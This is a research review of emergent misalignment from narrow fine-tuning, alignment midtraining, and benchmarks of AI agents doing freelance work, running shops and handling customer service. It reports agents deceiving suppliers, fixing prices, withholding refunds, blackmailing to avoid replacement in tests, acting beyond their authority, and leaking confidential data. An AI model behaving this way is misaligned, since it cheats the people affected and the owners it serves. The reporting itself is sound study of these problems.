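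The leading explanation builds on this difference. During pre-training, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of characters, including villains. Fine-tuning it on answers a bad character would give may make it more likely to respond as that character in every context.

A simplified calculation shows why the request's purpose matters. Suppose a model starts with a 99% chance of playing a helpful assistant and a 1% chance of playing a malicious one. The helpful assistant slips a flaw into ordinary code 1% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time. After a single flawed answer, the probability of the malicious assistant is

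(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

After two flawed answers, the probability rises from 1% to about 99%. If a teacher asks for flawed code, both assistants supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning could push the model in the same direction, though it doesn't perform this calculation.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI, reproduced the effect and found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The study attributed the misalignment to internal features that represent misaligned characters.

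Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by changing such features directly in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, as the explanation predicts.

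Other evidence also suggests that the tendency exists before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training to partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. However, the mechanism is not settled. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that separately trained models can develop similar patterns of activity without using the same components to produce them.

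The effect can even pass through data that look meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers, and training another model on them could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with dark associations, such as 666. So a company that trains on another model's output can't rule out the problem by reading the data.

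### Replications and their limits

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, training each open model twice. They compared each fine-tuned model with the same model trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, did so in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

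Larger models were more susceptible on average, but this correlation depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters. The size used for one of them, GPT-4o, is an outside estimate.

Misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning. Across the seven affected runs, the last saved version without significant misalignment had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Stopping there kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the runs. OpenAI doesn't give customers enough saved versions of GPT-4o to do this, so the researchers tried a much lower learning rate. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

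The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is preventable, but its medical experiment limits that claim. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the main test. The misalignment appeared early, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of task performance. This is partly because the test questions are about harm and safety, which overlap with what the models had learned to say. Stopping early worked better for preserving truthfulness on other subjects.

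Repairing a misaligned model can also look easier than it is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to do it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They tested only one model, though they did reproduce the original effect.

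The usual measure, an overall rate of misalignment, can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, and that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. A single rate can also mix up lost ability with changed conduct, since a damaged model may give dangerous advice because it has lost the ability to identify the danger. The paper measures each of eight behaviours, tests ability separately, and compares each model with one trained on matching harmless data.

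It is unclear how much this matters for an ordinary company, because these experiments used deliberately bad answers, whereas a company's data usually contain honest mistakes among mostly correct labels. The subtle errors in OpenAI's study are still a reason for caution, because a quick review of the training data could miss them.

### Training on documents about good values

If bad examples can change a model's behavior far from the training task, good examples might too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' misalignment score fell from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after further training but persisted.

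Companies have since tried adding such documents during midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Anthropic found large benefits in two studies it published in May 2026, while OpenAI had found none on agent tests two months earlier.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can change how it generalizes from the fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned two models on the same statements of preference, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One model had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

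The researchers then tested models as email agents that discover a plan to replace them and can prevent it by harmful means, such as leaking company data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude models. Their documents were about the company's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of o4-mini on the midtraining documents from Tice and colleagues.

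| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Explanations of a model's intended values | Discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI | Fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses the good action |
| Later examples of good conduct | Yes | In some versions | None |
| Later reinforcement learning | None | Tasks that reward harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning questions |
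| Effect on misconduct | From 68% to 5% in one model and 54% to 7% in another | Blackmail from 65% to 19%, before reinforcement learning | No significant difference on agent tests |

OpenAI also trained one model on documents about badly behaved AI and another on neither kind of document. On multiple-choice questions close in content to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On most chat tests, the two models trained on these documents scored about the same. On agent tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, none of the three stood out overall.

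The results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues found that training on documents alone produced far less improvement than training on documents and then on examples of good conduct. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so it should have expected a much smaller benefit, given Li and colleagues' results.

The later reinforcement learning also differed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits survived it, but their tasks rewarded harmlessness and so would probably reinforce the documents' message. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers, not the values described in the documents. Anthropic's result therefore doesn't show that the values would survive a long run of ordinary coding tasks.

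The tests differed too. Only one of OpenAI's scenarios, blackmail to avoid replacement, closely matches Anthropic's, and in it OpenAI's model trained on good documents did behave better than the other two. OpenAI's coding tests measured something closer to whether a model learns to cheat when training rewards cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent that.

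Other experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that including ethical reasoning in training helps good conduct carry over. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked equally well, although the model faced no temptation in them and used no tools.

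### How little it takes to undo the effect

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining under less favourable conditions, using models that assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-dealing charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

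Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%. A model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers shifted in the opposite direction, but less strongly.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a different model, the charter documents raised adherence to the charter by 34 points after imitation training, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, even though the examples never contradicted the charter. This supports the view that later training explains part of the difference between the Anthropic and OpenAI results.

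In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Text describing the other two raised compliance with them unevenly, from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

The setting was simple, and most conditions had only one training run. The researchers also acknowledge that the big developers may have better methods. Harmless fine-tuning may do less damage than fine-tuning on conflicting examples. According to the forum post *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, Tice and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning did not undo the gains from their documents.

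A company that fine-tunes a model on its own past decisions may not know whether 2% of them put profit ahead of a rule the company wants the model to follow. Asking the model won't reveal this. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that wasn't.

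## General-purpose agents doing paid work and running shops

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used general models without fine-tuning them. These models start a job with only written instructions and some tools. Tests built from paid projects measure how well they do the work. Running a shop or help desk also tests whose interests they serve, because the owner writes their instructions but they talk mostly with customers.

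### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent can complete a whole freelance project. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers from the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After removing unsuitable samples and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, such as an animated advertisement for a tree surgeon and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

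Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed grading checklists, but found that a design could meet every item on the list and still fall short of professional standards.

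Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores, from July 2026. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Fable 5's 7.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 is slightly more than the margin of error of about 6 points. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

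Part of the rise comes from a better set-up. The three newer models worked in the strongest software available for their model family, with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, which improved results. The Center for AI Safety doesn't report how much of the gain came from this set-up.

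Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. If it had spent all of that each time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, well above the median human price. Most attempts cost less, but a buyer would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable ones.

*Work that only looks finished*

For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. This could be a goal mismatch, since the picture would please someone who didn't open the 3D model. But GPT-5.5 may have been unable to build a better one and used the picture as the nearest substitute.

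An AI grader would often miss such faults. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human scores on earlier models. The grader then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The grader still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a company could use one like it to choose between agents, but not to decide whether to pay for a particular piece of work.

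The time a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, since agents' success rates didn't fall on projects that took people longer. Agents finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they still can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### Office tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests smaller pieces of work, and models have done far better on it. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and OpenAI has published 220 of these. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

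In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating professionals 47.6% of the time. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this figure using sample tasks. But GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval concentrates on work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration, while the Remote Labor Index has more design, video and audio. A company can therefore expect very different results from the same model when it needs an animation rather than a memo.

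More recent scores compare models with one another, so they don't show how often a professional would still do better. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, an independent rerun, rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are level. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also open-weight, which helps companies that want to adapt a model.

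### What a complete brief leaves out

Both benchmarks give the model most of the information it needs. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional who did the work supplied the brief and files, so they contained enough information to finish it. The researchers also removed projects that required contact with other people. Employees often have to find out things that no brief mentions, such as a client's dislike of formal language or which manager must approve refunds. The tests therefore provide good evidence about a model's ability but very little about how it copes with missing information.

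Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar criticism of these two benchmarks and APEX-Agents. They expect better scores to go with greater usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession. Patwardhan and colleagues found that supplying more context improved results on GDPval, as did more reasoning and better supporting software.

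The choice of occupations also affects the result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that selecting fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because many jobs don't justify the price of the best models. Its test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first. That selection suits the aim of tracking frontier models, but a small firm with invoices to process will learn more from GDPval's administrative tasks.

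The research group Epoch AI gave six current models real tasks from its staff (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on Epoch's general index of capabilities. The test was small, and Epoch was both employer and judge, but it comes closer than the public benchmarks to what a company would experience.

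### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and talked to customers over Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and acted as the wholesalers without telling the agent.

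Under its instructions, Claudius owned the business, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published part contains no rule about discounts.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. When employees became keen on tungsten cubes, Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out.

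Customers also talked Claudius into many discounts and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff. It replied, "You make an excellent point!" and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. A helpful assistant normally serves the person it is talking to. In a shop, that person is a customer who wants a low price, while the owner, who wants a profit, isn't in the conversation. Giving in to the customer resembles sycophancy, but it can also cost the owner money.

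The discounts are the best evidence for this explanation. Claudius could state why they were a bad idea, so it had the information it needed. Its errors also consistently favoured the customer. But it may also have lost track of its plan. The shop's full history was too long for the model's input, so Claudius depended on notes. Anthropic lists memory as a serious problem in this phase.

Helpfulness explains only some of what went wrong. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost about $15 online in the US. Buying them would have pleased the customer and earned the shop about $85, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Claudius also lost money on the cubes partly because it didn't look up a price, much as Muse Spark never opened the accounting document it needed.

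On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after it invented a meeting in which someone told it the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

### New models, tools and a chief executive

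Anthropic's later report *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, for which the company changed most of the setup. Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model, again without any training as a shopkeeper. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

| Problem | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sales below cost | Displayed the cost of every item and improved web search | Weeks with a loss largely disappeared |
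| Careless quotes and delivery dates | Required a check of both before any offer | Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became realistic |
| Discounts and free goods | Added an AI chief executive, then firmer instructions | Discounts fell by about 80% and free goods by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| Staff who set out to trick the agent | Newer models, tools and instructions | The agents remained easy to fool |

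Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. But it made many changes at once, and the employees who were the customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, was a poor check on Claudius. It refused more than 100 requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so they probably had the same habits. Before Anthropic gave them stricter instructions, they also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The reviewing agent in the Remote Labor Index was more useful, perhaps because it had a written brief to check the work against.

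The new tools helped little with unusual requests. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix a price now for onions delivered in January, both agents responded enthusiastically. Seymour Cash cancelled the deal after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The model had very probably seen text about this law in training, so it may have failed to apply knowledge it had. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security guard. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum.

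In a trial outside Anthropic, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over a version of the shop with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined. These customers were trying to break the system, so the trial tested resistance to manipulation more than skill at ordinary trading. An owner could guard against some of this with checkout software that rejects any price below cost, whatever the customer says.

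Anthropic now attributes many of the problems to training for helpfulness, which it thinks led the agents to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. The refunds and discounts fit this explanation. But neither report compares the model with a version that lacks this training, so the evidence is weaker than in the o3 experiment.

Andon Labs has since opened a larger shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness, but someone had to remind it of the policy before it acted. This suggests that memory was still a problem more than a year after Claudius went back to offering discount codes. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a newspaper reporter's account of a shop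 with no customers that was losing money fast. New shops can fail for many reasons, and one visit can't establish how much of the trouble Luna caused.

### Agents told to maximise profit

In Andon Labs' simulations, agents have often made the opposite error and treated other people badly to make money. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company's first vending simulation, however, mainly showed agents getting confused. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine, declared the business closed, and then sent an emergency email about the fees it was still being charged.

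Newer models have largely overcome this. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can, finding suppliers and negotiating by email. GPT-6 Astra's average score, measured as its final bank balance, was $15,515, about 31 times its starting money.

These agents are still not expert managers. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple rule for when to reorder stock. A company considering an agent for such work should first compare it with a similar rule, as the invoice study compared its models with a supplier lookup table.

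*Lies, cartels and refunds*

Claude Opus 4.6 finished its year with about $8,000 in February 2026. Claude World, quoting Andon Labs, describes some of the model's methods. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from that firm, and obtained a 40% price cut. It had in fact bought from competitors. It also avoided paying refunds and listed this among the year's successful strategies. When several agents competed at one location, it organised a price-fixing agreement.

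Conduct hasn't improved steadily since then. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model fixed prices less and showed no deception of the kind seen earlier, but also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the next model reversed some of this progress. Fable 5 invented a rival quote to bargain with a supplier. In a separate set of simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

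Fable 5 could recognise the problem with its own behaviour, so ignorance of the law doesn't explain it. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered it under the name of market stabilisation. Despite its misconduct, it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it to.

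Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented supplier quotes, broke 11 truces with competitors and paid $8.54 in refunds. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three fixed prices, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 and Opus 5.5 $9,235, so both high and low earners deceived suppliers.

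*Whose goal is it?*

Andon Labs instructed agents to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance, which makes these results hard to interpret. One defence of the models is that bluffing in a game isn't dishonest if the player can tell a game from real life. The counterargument is that a model with ethical standards should keep to them whatever its instructions, and that such a test should check whether it does.

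A real owner who asks for maximum profit usually has other requirements they don't state. Price-fixing can lead to prosecution, and customers who don't get refunds may not return. An agent that fixes prices and withholds refunds to maximise one year's balance is following the instruction too literally to serve the owner's interests. Claudius made the opposite mistake by giving away the owner's money whenever a customer asked politely.

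The two sets of results come from different models, instructions and customers, and Claudius faced real people who enjoyed tricking it. The results therefore don't show that newer models have replaced one fault with the other. Running one model in the same shop, first with an instruction to maximise profit at any cost and then with one to make an honest profit, would show how much the wording affects its behaviour.

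Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a customer's refund because customers were part of the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark's research paper. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and ranked 12th.

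That suspicion was partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. The result still makes it harder to predict how an agent would behave in a real business. It might be more honest when real people are affected, or it might mistake a genuine complaint for a test and ignore it.

### Customer service under written rules

Many companies have written rules for how staff should settle conflicts between the business and its customers, such as allowing returns only within 30 days. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent follows such rules. Another language model plays the customer, who may ask for something the policy forbids. The agent can look up and change records, and a program checks whether the database ends up as it should, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it was polite to the customer.

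The retail version has 115 tasks covering cancellations, returns, exchanges and the like, set in a shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026). Because the same request may arrive every day, Yao and colleagues measure repeated success as well as average success. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent completes a task correctly in all of k separate attempts. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

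C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials gets 75% for a single attempt, 54% for two in a row and 21% for four.

The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks scores 50% for any number of attempts, while one with an even chance on every task scores 0.4% when it must succeed on all eight attempts. The first is more useful because the company can give it the tasks it handles and send the rest to people. The Legal Agent Benchmark's all-pass rate covers only a single attempt.

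In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its score for eight attempts in retail was below 25%. These figures are too old to describe current agents. Later versions of the benchmark are more realistic. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds 114 telephone support tasks where the customer can also change settings, so the agent has to guide a person as well as operate its own tools. *CAST* describes another extension that varies the customer's personality.

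Simulated customers may be easier to deal with than real ones. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports criticism that simulated customers don't capture how unpredictable people are, and that a few kinds of business can't represent them all. Few simulated shoppers would spend days persuading an agent to give away its stock, as the *Wall Street Journal* reporters did.

*Keeping the company's secrets*

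Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, built *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) to test agents on sales, customer service and other business work. It covers companies that sell to consumers and companies that sell to other businesses. In its confidentiality test, someone asks the agent for sensitive information, such as another customer's details. The agent can find the information, but passes only if it recognises the risk and declines.

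Leading agents completed about 58% of the ordinary tasks when they received all the information in one message, and about 35% when they had to ask follow-up questions. They almost never protected confidential information unless instructed to. Those instructions made them refuse more often, but often made them worse at the ordinary tasks.

These results predate the current models. The initial failure to refuse is easy to understand in an assistant trained to answer questions, and it harms the company in the same way Claudius's discounts did. The instructions can cause the opposite error, leaving a customer's legitimate question unanswered. A company can avoid part of this trade-off by giving the agent access only to the records of the customer it is serving, so that it has no other customers' details to disclose.
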